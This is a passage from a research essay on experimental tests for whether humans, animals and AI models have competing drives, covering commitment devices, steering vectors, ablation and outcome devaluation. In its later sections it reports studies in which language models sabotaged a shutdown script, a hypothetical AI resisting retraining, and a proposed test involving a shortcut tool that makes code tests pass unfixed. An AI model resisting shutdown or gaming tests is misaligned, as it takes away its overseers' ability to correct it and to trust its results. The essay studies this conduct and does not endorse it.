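The function $u$ gives the value of a meal when it is the only one on the menu, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. If the agent passes up the most tempting meal, its utility falls by the difference in temptation between that meal and the one it eats. Let salad have $u=5$ and $v=0$, and cake $u=2$ and $v=2$.

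| Menu | Meal chosen | $u+v$ of that meal | Highest $v$ on the menu | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cake | Cake | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The agent would pay up to 2 to keep cake off the menu, even though it would eat the salad either way. If the cake's temptation were above 3, the agent would eat the cake, and adding salad to the menu would be worth nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) claim in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that, in finite settings, their approach covers all the behaviour that economists had explained by preferences that change over time.

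The model allows an agent with one goal to prefer a shorter menu by treating "salad while resisting cake" as a worse outcome than "salad". A single-goal account can always add such details, but this one makes the testable prediction that some people will pay to avoid temptations they would have resisted.

In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people like Gul and Pesendorfer's agent, who prefers not to have a temptation available even when able to resist it. Participants had to do a tedious task and could be tempted to read a story instead of concentrating on it. They ranked menus that did or didn't give access to the story. A random mechanism then determined which menu they got, so some people who had asked to be without the story had to work with it available. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and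 Pesendorfer's agent would, and virtually all of those who then faced the temptation resisted it. Expecting to give in therefore can't be the only reason they wanted the restriction. However, the offer of a story may have distracted them, and a person whose one goal was to do the task well would also want a distraction removed. Offering an equally noticeable but dull text would help to measure how much of the demand for restriction came from wanting to avoid distraction.

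Even if the model is right, it is unclear whether it describes one agent or two. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, derive the same values for menus from a contest between a Planner, which maximises $u+v$, and a Doer, which maximises only $v$. Each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In equilibrium, their chances are proportional to what they stand to gain. The Planner gains 1 if the agent eats salad instead of cake (5 against 4), and the Doer gains 2 if the agent eats cake. The agent therefore eats salad a third of the time. Judged by $u$ in the morning, the menu with both meals is worth

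$$\tfrac13\times5+\tfrac23\times2=3,$$

exactly as before. Having cake on the menu costs the agent 2 in either version, through the strain of resisting in one and through sometimes giving in in the other.

Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove more generally that whenever Gul and Pesendorfer's formula fits an agent's choice of menus, so does a model in which the agent later gives in to temptation completely but can't predict how strong the temptation will be. To tell these models apart, an observer also has to see what the agent picks from the menu. The agent that resists with effort would always eat the salad, while the one that gives in would eat it a third of the time. Toussaert's participants behaved more like the agent that resists, but a Planner that always wins after a struggle would behave that way too.

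Changing the temptation would be more informative, because $v$ represents a separate drive only if something can raise it without changing $u$. Suppose the smell of baking raises the cake's temptation from 2 to 2.5. The agent should now pay up to 2.5 to remove cake from the menu, while the difference in value between a salad-only menu and a cake-only menu should stay at 3. If both amounts changed, the smell might have made the agent value cake more overall, as a change in its needs would.

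### How much people want to be bound

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that restricted access to their own money, and 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one. Ashraf and colleagues had earlier asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums, one smaller and sooner, the other larger and later. Women who were more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones, as a hyperbolic discounter would be, were significantly more likely to open an account. This link between women's answers and opening an account is better evidence of competing drives than the number of accounts opened, because a person with one goal could also use a locked account to help refuse relatives who ask for money.

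After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in the control group. *When Commitment Fails* describes another experiment, in which low-income savers chose their own plan of regular payments and their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. The penalties may have been too small to hold them to the plan, as we might expect if people underestimate how strong a rival drive will become. But people with a single goal would also default if they met unexpected bills, so it would help to compare defaults among savers whose incomes stayed steady.

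Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, doubt that demand for commitment contracts is strong evidence about self-control. In an experiment with 1,248 people, they offered contracts that penalised participants for going to the gym too little and gave them no chance of making a profit. Many people accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of them also accepted a contract to go to the gym less, although a person who struggles to exercise has no obvious reason to want both.

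Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to errors in how people value the contracts. Suppose that signing would make everyone £5 worse off, but people misjudge its value by a random amount with a standard deviation of £10. About 31 per cent would sign, although nobody should. Such errors inflate the demand for anything that few people really want, because many more people can mistakenly accept it than mistakenly refuse it.

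Two other findings support the same conclusion. People's measured inconsistency over time had little to do with whether they took a contract, unlike in the result for women in the Philippines. Demand also fell when the researchers made people more aware of this inconsistency. Someone who realises that they will probably skip the gym anyway has good reason to refuse a penalty for it. The contract for fewer visits serves as the same kind of check as the harmless early key in Ainslie's experiment. Many of the gym members failed this check, which his three pigeons had passed.

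The laboratory study *Restricting Temptations* found a closer link between impatience and the benefits of binding. Participants chose the larger, later reward more often when they could rule out the smaller one in advance than when they had to resist it by willpower. Those who gave in most often in the willpower task benefited most. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model likewise predicts that the most impulsive agents will prefer precommitment most strongly overall. However, the participants who gave in most often also had the most room to improve, so the study would be more convincing if the researchers had measured impulsiveness in a separate task.

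### Binding oneself with only one goal

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who seem to have two selves, and *"Eyes Open" Self Control* quotes his description of "one who wants clean lungs and long life and another who adores tobacco". But he is better known for showing, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that an agent with no inner conflict can gain by limiting its options when dealing with others. Suppose a seller who wants only money would accept as little as £60 for a bicycle, and the buyer would pay up to £100. If the seller first signs an agreement to give a friend £50 if the price falls below £90, the buyer can no longer hope to get the bicycle for £70. Similarly, a shopkeeper who installs a safe that nobody can open before morning gives robbers less reason to threaten the staff.

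An agent may also bind itself because it expects to make mistakes. Someone who hands over their car keys before drinking may want the same things after drinking, but judge the risks less accurately. Or an agent may expect someone to tamper with its goal. An AI system that wanted only to make paperclips, and expected its developers to retrain it to collect stamps, would have a reason to stop its later self from changing the plan. Herd's example of an assistant that ranks its goals and then protects the ranking is therefore ambiguous, because the assistant might be settling a conflict or defending the only goal it has left.

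An experimenter can design a test to remove these reasons. The choice should be private, so that nobody can react to it, and the agent should practise with the full menu until it understands every option. The experimenter should then charge a small price for removing a tempting option and the same price for removing one that doesn't tempt the agent. As in Toussaert's design, the experimenter should sometimes leave the menu unchanged at random, to see what the agent does when the option remains.

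An experimenter could let people who have just eaten pay to limit the snacks available to them later, when they will be hungry. Someone with one goal should leave that choice to their later self, who will know better how much food they need. If people pay to remove the crisps but not an equally unhealthy snack they dislike, they probably expect to rank the options differently later. But they might also pay because they think hunger will cloud their judgement. The experimenter could check this by asking them, once they are hungry, to estimate how each snack will affect their health and how they will feel an hour after eating it. If their answers are as accurate as before, poor judgement can't explain why they paid.

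A language model's talk about self-binding is weaker evidence than a choice in which it gives something up. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up nothing when it suggested to Herd that it should prevent its future self from reinterpreting its goals. The simulated learners do give up options, but they show only that a designer can build a precommitting agent by combining several discount rates. They don't show that training would produce one.

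A researcher could give a model a limited budget for a long programming task and a tool that makes the tests pass without fixing the underlying fault. Before starting, the model could spend some of the budget to disable the tool. A model that wanted only to fix the fault could leave the tool alone and keep the money. A model with drives both to do sound work and to pass tests might pay to disable it, particularly if it had seen itself use the tool in earlier attempts.

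The model might also pay because it had read a lot of human advice about avoiding temptation, or because it wanted the researcher to see it behaving well. To check for these motives, the researcher could offer to disable a tool that looks just as improper but doesn't help to pass the tests. Either motive would lead the model to pay for that too. The researcher should also leave the shortcut in place after some of the payments, chosen at random. If the model then used it more often when the deadline was close, and its other errors did not also become more common, a drive to pass the tests would be a better explanation than a general fear of making mistakes.

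## Additive and interactive effects of interventions

An experimenter who can change two of an agent's tendencies separately can also change both at once. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, the effects are *additive*, and otherwise they *interact*. Additive effects do not show that an agent has separate drives, although psychologists have long treated them as a sign that two manipulations act on different parts of the mind. An agent with one goal can show additive effects as easily as an agent with several drives, and whether effects add up depends on the scale of measurement.

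### Sternberg's reasoning

Saul Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced the additive-factor method, which uses reaction times to divide a mental process into stages. Suppose someone has to name the ink colour of a printed word. They recognise the colour and then find its name. Pale ink slows recognition by 40 milliseconds, and a word that spells a different colour slows naming by 100. If naming starts only when recognition has finished, the total time is the sum of the two stage times, so pale ink and a conflicting word together should add 140 milliseconds. If both manipulations affected the same stage, there would be no particular reason to expect exactly 140.

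This argument assumes that the stages follow one another, that each manipulation affects only one of them, and that slowing one stage doesn't change how long the other takes. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, showed that manipulations of separate processes generally interact when some of the processes run at the same time. For example, suppose two processes start together and take 300 and 250 milliseconds, and the response occurs when both have finished. Slowing the first process by 100 milliseconds delays the response from 300 to 400 milliseconds, and slowing the second by the same amount delays it to 350. Slowing both gives 400 milliseconds, whereas adding the two separate delays would give 450.

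Effects can also be additive without successive stages. In *The Meaning of Additive Reaction-Time Effects* (1993), Roberts and Sternberg discuss a model in which each trial uses only one of several alternative pathways. If two pathways each handle half the trials, slowing one by 100 milliseconds adds 50 milliseconds to the average time, regardless of the other's speed. Drives that take turns controlling behaviour would be pathways of this kind.

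Sternberg later extended the idea beyond reaction times. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), he looks for two parts of a process that can be changed separately, each by a different manipulation that leaves the other part alone. Such a part is close to what a drive is meant to be. A *pure measure* reflects a single part, so the experimenter can check directly what each manipulation affects. A *composite measure*, such as total reaction time, reflects several parts, so the experimenter also has to know how they combine. An agent's choice between two options is a composite measure because it depends on how attractive each option is.

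### How the scale changes the answer

Unlike durations, probabilities usually don't add up. Suppose the maze mouse goes to the cheese with probability $p$, and its log-odds of doing so, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 2. Intervention A lowers the log-odds by 2, B lowers them by 1, and both together lower them by 3, so the effects add in log-odds but not in probability.

| Intervention | Log-odds of choosing the cheese | Probability |
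|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 |
| A and B | −1 | 0.27 |

The effects of A and B on the log-odds add exactly, but their effects on the probability do not, because a given change in log-odds changes the probability more near one half than near 0 or 1. The probability falls by 0.38 with A, 0.15 with B and 0.61 with both, which is more than the separate falls combined (0.53). A researcher who looked only at probabilities might wrongly conclude that A and B reinforce each other. If the log-odds had started at 0, the same interventions would have lowered the probability by 0.38 and 0.23 separately but by only 0.45 together, and they would have seemed to interfere.

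*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, so researchers have to specify how the two are related before they interpret an interaction. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable if some rescaling that keeps the results in the same order would make the effects additive. The interaction in the table is removable because converting to log-odds removes it.

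A crossover, in which one intervention reverses the effect of the other, is not removable. Suppose A lowers the chance of choosing the cheese from 0.6 to 0.4 without B, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 with B. Any rescaling $f$ that preserves order must keep $f(0.6)>f(0.4)$ and $f(0.7)>f(0.5)$, so

$$f(0.6)+f(0.7)>f(0.4)+f(0.5).$$

If the effects were additive, the two sides would be equal. A crossover therefore shows a real interaction, but it does not show that the agent has a second goal. The salt-starved rats showed a reversal like this, and a single goal can explain their behaviour.

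Mistakes about scale are easy to make. Domingue and colleagues (2022) found that statistical models that assume the wrong kind of outcome tend to produce interactions that don't exist. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn about yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor and a ceiling. Researchers who study drives mostly have to rely on these measures, because they record which option an animal took or how a judge scored a text from 0 to 100.

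### Why additive effects don't count goals

Even on the right scale, the table fits a mouse with one goal. Suppose a single utility function gives a piece of cheese points for size and freshness, and the log-odds of choosing the cheese equal its utility minus the corner's. If shrinking the cheese lowers its utility by two points and letting it go stale lowers it by one, doing both lowers it by three. A mouse with a drive for cheese and a drive for the corner would give the same results if A weakened the cheese drive by two points, B strengthened the corner drive by one, and the log-odds equalled the cheese drive minus the corner drive.

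Interactions are equally ambiguous, because an agent with one goal can also produce them. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the value of the cheese by the chance of getting it. If the cheese is worth 4 and certain, halving either its value or its chance lowers the expected value by 2, but halving both lowers it by 3, not 4. Keramati and Gutkin's forager also has a single goal, but its needs interact because thirst makes a meal less valuable.

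Competing drives that suppress each other can produce an interaction too. Suppose each drive loses two points for every point of the other's original strength but can't fall below zero, and the log-odds equal the difference between the remaining strengths. With a cheese drive of 6 and a corner drive of 1, the cheese drive is reduced to 4 and the corner drive to zero, so the log-odds are 4. Weakening the cheese drive by 3 lowers the log-odds by 3, and strengthening the corner drive by 1 lowers them by 2. If these effects added, doing both would lower the log-odds by 5, but it reduces both drives to zero, so the log-odds fall by only 4. Without the floor at zero, the log-odds would always be three times the difference between the original strengths, so the effects would add despite the suppression.

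Additivity is evidence about how influences combine, but it doesn't establish how many goals they serve. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's work, raises a similar problem for mental modules. A theory of modules may imply a certain pattern of data, but researchers usually want to infer the number of modules from the pattern, and nonlinear effects make that much harder.

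### Two steering vectors at once

Researchers can apply two interventions to a network by adding two steering vectors to its activations, as Mini and colleagues did with cheese and corner vectors in the maze network. Many recent experiments do this to change a language model's personality or writing style. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for ten traits, then added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", separately and together, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the responses from 0 to 100.

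| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Prediction from adding the separate effects | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

The joint scores are very close to the sums, but for inventiveness and nervousness this mainly shows that each vector barely affected the other's trait, much as Sternberg's pure measures require. Only carelessness responded noticeably to both vectors, and it rose by just 8.4 points. If we treat the scores as percentages and add the effects in log-odds, the prediction for carelessness becomes 12.9. The table gives no margins of error to help choose between the scales.

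Feng and colleagues' scores aren't additive even for two doses of the same vector. One dose of the "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 32.6 points, and a second raised it by 51.2. The steps are still unequal in log-odds, at about 1.7 and 3.6. The "dependable" vector had almost no effect, because the model already scored 93.5 without it.

In another experiment, the researchers held an "outgoing" vector at one dose and varied a "compassionate" vector. Outgoingness stayed within 1.2 points of its level without the compassionate vector, which they interpret as causal independence. But one negative dose of the compassionate vector lowered compassion by only 5.7 points here, compared with 19 points when they used that vector alone. If the questions were comparable, the outgoing vector considerably weakened the compassionate vector's effect. They tested only one outgoing dose, so the experiment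 can't show how the interaction changes with that dose.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, such as humorous, sarcastic and optimistic, in the model Qwen3-8B. They compared each trait's score after applying both traits' vectors with its score after applying its own vector alone. In 64 pairs, neither trait lost more than 20 points and both scored at least 50. In 67 pairs, one trait dominated, and in the other 40, both lost more than 20 points.

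All 40 of those failures came from the 120 pairs in which the model expressed neither trait strongly by default. When at least one trait was already strong, it usually persisted, perhaps because it didn't depend on its vector. Some traits also conflict in meaning, so a response can hardly be both optimistic and sombre, whatever happens inside the model. Zeng and colleagues tested each vector at only one, very high strength and didn't try random vectors of the same size, so part of the interference may come from disturbing the network too much.

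Vectors for writing styles combined less well than the inventive and nervous vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined vectors for styles such as rhetorical questions, emojis and a formal tone in two small models, Llama and Qwen. With two vectors at once, the average style score was 15.7 to 40.1 points lower than with one, depending on the model and the method of combination. Some methods averaged the vectors, which can reduce the dose of each. But scores also fell by 18.9 points in Llama and 26.6 in Qwen when the researchers applied each vector at its full dose in a different layer. The text often became incoherent too, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that one style suppressed the other.

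Vectors can interfere for several technical reasons. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that vectors differ in length, so the longer one can dominate the sum, and which one is longer can change from layer to layer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a result by Taimeskhanov and colleagues on normalisation, the step that rescales a network's activations. At very large doses, normalisation pushes the output towards the same limit whatever the prompt, so differences visible at small doses disappear. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduced interference by training each new vector with the earlier ones already active. If a better way of making vectors removes an interaction, the interaction was probably not a conflict between the model's own drives.

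### Examples and steering on one grid

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran a more complete test, with one vector and one change to the prompt. They showed a Llama model up to 128 example answers that fitted a certain persona, such as someone interested in science, and also added a vector for that persona at many strengths. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as the persona would. Their formula for the log-odds is

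$$L = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the vector, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is the starting level. The exponent makes each extra example count for less than the one before. The two effects add in log-odds, so the probability can jump suddenly when a small extra dose takes the model past the halfway point. In five main sets of questions, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It stopped working when the vector became too strong.

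Bigelow and colleagues explain the additivity by saying that the examples and the vector both change the same belief, about which persona the model should follow. If so, the additive effects would come from two interventions on one quantity, whereas Sternberg would have taken additive reaction times as a sign of separate stages. Prompts and vectors don't always combine additively. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode the vectors.

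### A grid that could separate the accounts

A more informative experiment would test every combination of doses and also measure each suspected drive on its own. For example, a researcher could ask a model to advise a shopper while steering it with one vector for thrift and another for quality. Before looking at any choice between price and quality, the researcher would ask how far the shopper should walk to save £1, and how far to get the better of two beers at the same price. The two distances would measure concern for money and concern for quality separately.

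Suppose the model recommends walking up to 10 minutes to save £1 and up to 20 minutes to get the better beer. If it trades money against quality consistently, it should recommend paying up to £2 extra for that beer. Suppose also that one dose of the thrift vector doubles the first limit to 20 minutes, and one dose of the quality vector doubles the second to 40 minutes.

| Vectors added | Walk to save £1 (minutes) | Walk for the better beer (minutes) | Highest extra price (£) |
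|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Thrift | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Quality | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Both | 20 | 40 | 2 |

One vector halves the price from £2 to £1, and the other doubles it from £2 to £4. Adding these effects in pounds (−1 and +2) predicts a price of £3 with both vectors, instead of the actual £2. The effects do add on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling cancel. Since the price is a ratio of the two walks, the researcher can choose this scale before running the experiment, instead of searching afterwards for one that makes the effects add.

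Five doses of each vector, including zero, would give 25 combinations. Sternberg also discusses the advantages of using more than two levels of each factor. Here, the extra levels would let the researcher see where an effect starts to level off. The doses should be small enough to keep the text coherent. Random vectors of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers.

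The researcher would then fit rival models to some of the combinations and use them to predict the rest:

- If each vector changes a separate weight, each should affect only its own walk, and the ratio of the walks should predict the price throughout the grid.
- If the drives suppress each other, strengthening the concern for quality should also shorten the walk to save £1.
- If the drives take turns, repeated answers should cluster around a low price and a high price, with few in between.
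- If both vectors change a single belief, such as how rich the shopper is, some dose of one should be able to replace a dose of the other on every question.

Separate weights would fit the definition of drives, but a single goal with two changed beliefs could produce the same behaviour. The vectors might have made the model think that the shopper was poorer and that the better beer was of even higher quality. The researcher could check for this by asking the model to estimate the shopper's budget and rate the beers, or by stating the budget and the beers' quality in the prompt. The researcher could then replace the vectors with ordinary conversations about thrift and quality, to see whether the weights also shift when nobody alters the network.

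## Removing one tendency and leaving the others intact

If an agent has separate drives, an experimenter should be able to remove one and leave the rest working. Suppose one intervention stops an animal from seeking food but not water, and another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation* and usually infer from it that the two tendencies depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a network by ablating some of its units or subtracting a steering vector, such as the cheese vector in the maze network.

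Losing only one tendency is weaker evidence of separate drives, because some tasks are harder than others. If finding food takes 80 per cent of an animal's normal capacity and finding water takes 50, an animal left with 60 per cent after general damage can still find water but not food. General damage could not produce an animal that finds food but not water, so such an animal rules out this explanation.

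### Double dissociations without separate drives

Some people with brain damage read concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract ones, such as "truth", and others do the opposite. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) describes a network that showed both patterns without having a separate part for each kind of word, so the patterns may not mean that the brain has such parts. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that Plaut trained one network to get from the spelling of both kinds of word to their meaning. The concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damaging those connections mainly affected concrete words, while damaging the feed-forward connections mainly affected abstract ones.

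Plaut's network did have two different sets of connections, so someone who inferred separate parts from the damage would have been right that they existed, but wrong to think that one was for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

Chance can produce the same pattern. Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to the extremes of ordinary variation. Suppose random damage lowers a network's scores on two tasks by an average of 20 points each, and the two losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. Among 1,000 damaged copies, about four should lose at least 40 points on the first task but no more than 10 on the second, and about four should show the reverse. A researcher who published only one of each would seem to have found two separate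 parts. Damaging the same part in many copies and reporting every result would prevent this mistake.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because they help with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that only that game needed. These transistors are not specific to one game, and Jonas and Kording warn that such results are unlikely to generalise to other games. Similarly, if removing part of an animal's brain stops it eating but not drinking,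 that part might control chewing rather than hold a food drive, so an experimenter should test many tendencies.

Even when an agent does have separate parts, they may be abilities that serve the same goal. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activity with activity from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. Han and colleagues attribute this structure to training on a single objective, predicting the next token. A model can therefore lose its grammar but keep its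 physical reasoning without having had a separate drive for each.

### Why an agent might stop seeking something

An animal that stops seeking food after an intervention may have lost a food drive. But an animal whose only goal is to survive could also stop for at least three reasons, and an experimenter can check each one.

| Single-goal explanation | Control measurement |
|---|---|
| It no longer perceives food. | Use the smell of food to mark where water is, and see whether the animal finds the water. |
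| It no longer knows how to reach food. | Put food directly in front of it, and see whether it eats. |
| It no longer believes that food helps it survive. | Feed it until it recovers its strength, and see whether it starts seeking food again. |

The last check is the least conclusive. A mistaken belief should change with new evidence, but it might not if the intervention also stopped the animal from learning.

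The intervention may also have made the animal generally weak or confused. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends checking that unrelated abilities are intact. It distinguishes an *ability*, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a *disposition*, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Only the loss of a disposition looks like the loss of a drive. For example, in the rat study *Cholinergic midbrain afferents modulate striatal circuits and shape encoding of action strategies*, the researchers checked that the drug used to control certain neurons did not change how far the rats moved or how much sugar they ate.

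An animal that passes every check may still never have had competing drives. An agent with one utility function could store the value of food in one place and the value of water in another. Erasing the value of food would then leave the value of water unchanged, even though the agent had always traded food against water at a fixed rate. Removing a tendency can therefore show that two values are separable, but an experimenter needs other tests to show that their weights shift with context.

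### Making the outcome worthless

An experimenter can remove the value of one outcome the agent works for without damaging the agent itself. If the agent worked only for that outcome, it should stop, so if it continues, something else must be sustaining the behaviour. Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation*.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until they ate far fewer pellets. A comparison group received pellets and injections at separate times. When both groups were later allowed to press the lever but given no food, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

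Withholding food in the final stage is essential because, if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned directly that it now led to something unpleasant. Because pressing produced nothing, they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets.

A simple formula shows what the test measures. Let pressing produce a pellet with probability $p$, let the pellet be worth $v$ and the effort cost $k$, and let $h$ be any attraction to pressing that doesn't depend on the pellet. The rat presses when

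$$pv+h>k.$$

Devaluation reduces $v$ to zero or below. A rat that pressed only to get pellets has $h=0$, so it should stop. If a rat keeps pressing, its $h$ must be greater than $k$.

*Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but may keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call the persistent behaviour a *habit*, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes as an action that an animal performs automatically, without its goal in mind. Unlike a drive, a habit pushes the animal towards a particular movement rather than an outcome. To tell them apart, an experimenter could replace the lever with a chain that does the same thing. A rat with a separate drive for something else the lever produces, such as a click, should learn to pull the chain,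 but a rat with only a habit of pressing should not.

An animal may also keep working because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome's value has changed. In *Instrumental Performance Following a Shift in Primary Motivation Depends on Incentive Learning* (1992), Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a new food, then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Balleine and Dickinson call learning an outcome's value through such experience *incentive learning*. A rat with one goal could therefore fail a devaluation test because it had no chance to learn the food's new value. Letting it taste the devalued food before the test would rule out this explanation.

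Devaluation may also reduce an animal's general motivation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press for one flavour of a liquid food. They gave each mouse 45 minutes' access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. The mice consumed similar amounts of both, so they should have been about equally full. Mice with limited training still pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

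Researchers have also tried to remove goal-directed pressing and habits separately. *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* describes rats in which researchers had disconnected part of the thalamus from part of the frontal cortex. These rats learned to press about as well as others, but devaluing the food affected their pressing differently. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, researchers inflamed another brain region and reported that this prevented rats from forming habits. But these rats also worked harder for food when each pellet required more presses, so the inflammation did not affect only habits. Goal-directed pressing and habits also normally get the rat the same food, so separating them would not show that the rat has two goals.

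### A key without a door

A devaluation test for a language model could remove the reason for a subgoal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through small mazes described in text. The model picked up the key in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the route, but in only 17 per cent of runs when the researchers removed the door. This suggests that the model picked up the key mostly to open the door, unlike the network in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, which kept gathering surplus keys.

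The model was still somewhat drawn to the key. Of the moves that didn't lead efficiently to the exit, 75 per cent went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up that key 67.3 per cent of the time. This could reflect a weak drive to collect keys, but the prompt had explained what keys do, so the model may have picked it up in case it was needed. The researchers could test the second explanation by asking the model whether the maze contains a door. They could also replace the key with an equally noticeable stone, and count how often the model crosses the same square when it is empty.

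A means may become more like a goal if an agent pursues it for long enough. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, had agents pursue another goal for a time as a means to their original one. The longer they did this, the more the goals they stated afterwards differed from the original. When nothing else pushed them towards the other goal, agents whose stated goal had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two. This resembles the effect of long training on rats, although the agents may just have been continuing the pattern in their own recent actions.

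### Resisting shutdown

The same reasoning helps explain an apparent drive for self-preservation. Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. A model with a drive to survive might do this, but so might one whose only goal was to finish the problems.

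Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a similar set-up in 2025 by changing the instructions and the timing of the shutdown. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately did what the instructions required, so looking through the computer's files first counted as a failure.

| Version given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied (%) |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7 |
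| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84 |
| Told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100 |
| Given the same priority, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100 |

The last version is the closest to outcome devaluation. Once the model has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps it finish, so a model that valued staying on only as a means should stop resisting. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. The results fit a single goal of doing what the user wants, plus uncertainty about which of two instructions matters more. The model's written reasoning when it failed to comply supports this explanation, because it was about needing to complete its task or save its progress.

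When the researchers added the priority instruction, they also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by doing nothing. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from clearer directions on how to comply, rather than from the priority itself.

Palisade's results are less clear-cut. In Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance*, some OpenAI models often disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their set-up and found that it worked less well than theirs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found, across thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, that the wording and position of the instruction affected the results. It links the resistance to unfinished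 tasks, so the two groups agree more than their different compliance rates might suggest.

A weak drive for self-preservation could have gone undetected in all these tests. If following an explicit instruction is worth 10 to a model and staying on is worth 1, the model will always shut down when told to. To look for such a drive, researchers could wait until the task is finished, tell the model that the user has no preference, and let it choose between shutting down and remaining idle. They should compare this with an equally unimportant choice, such as whether to close an empty file, in case the model just tends to leave things as they are.

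### Changing one trait of a language model

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, offer a more direct way to weaken one tendency in a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can make such a vector from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. They collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtract the network's average activations for the second group from its average activations for the first:

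$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}.$$

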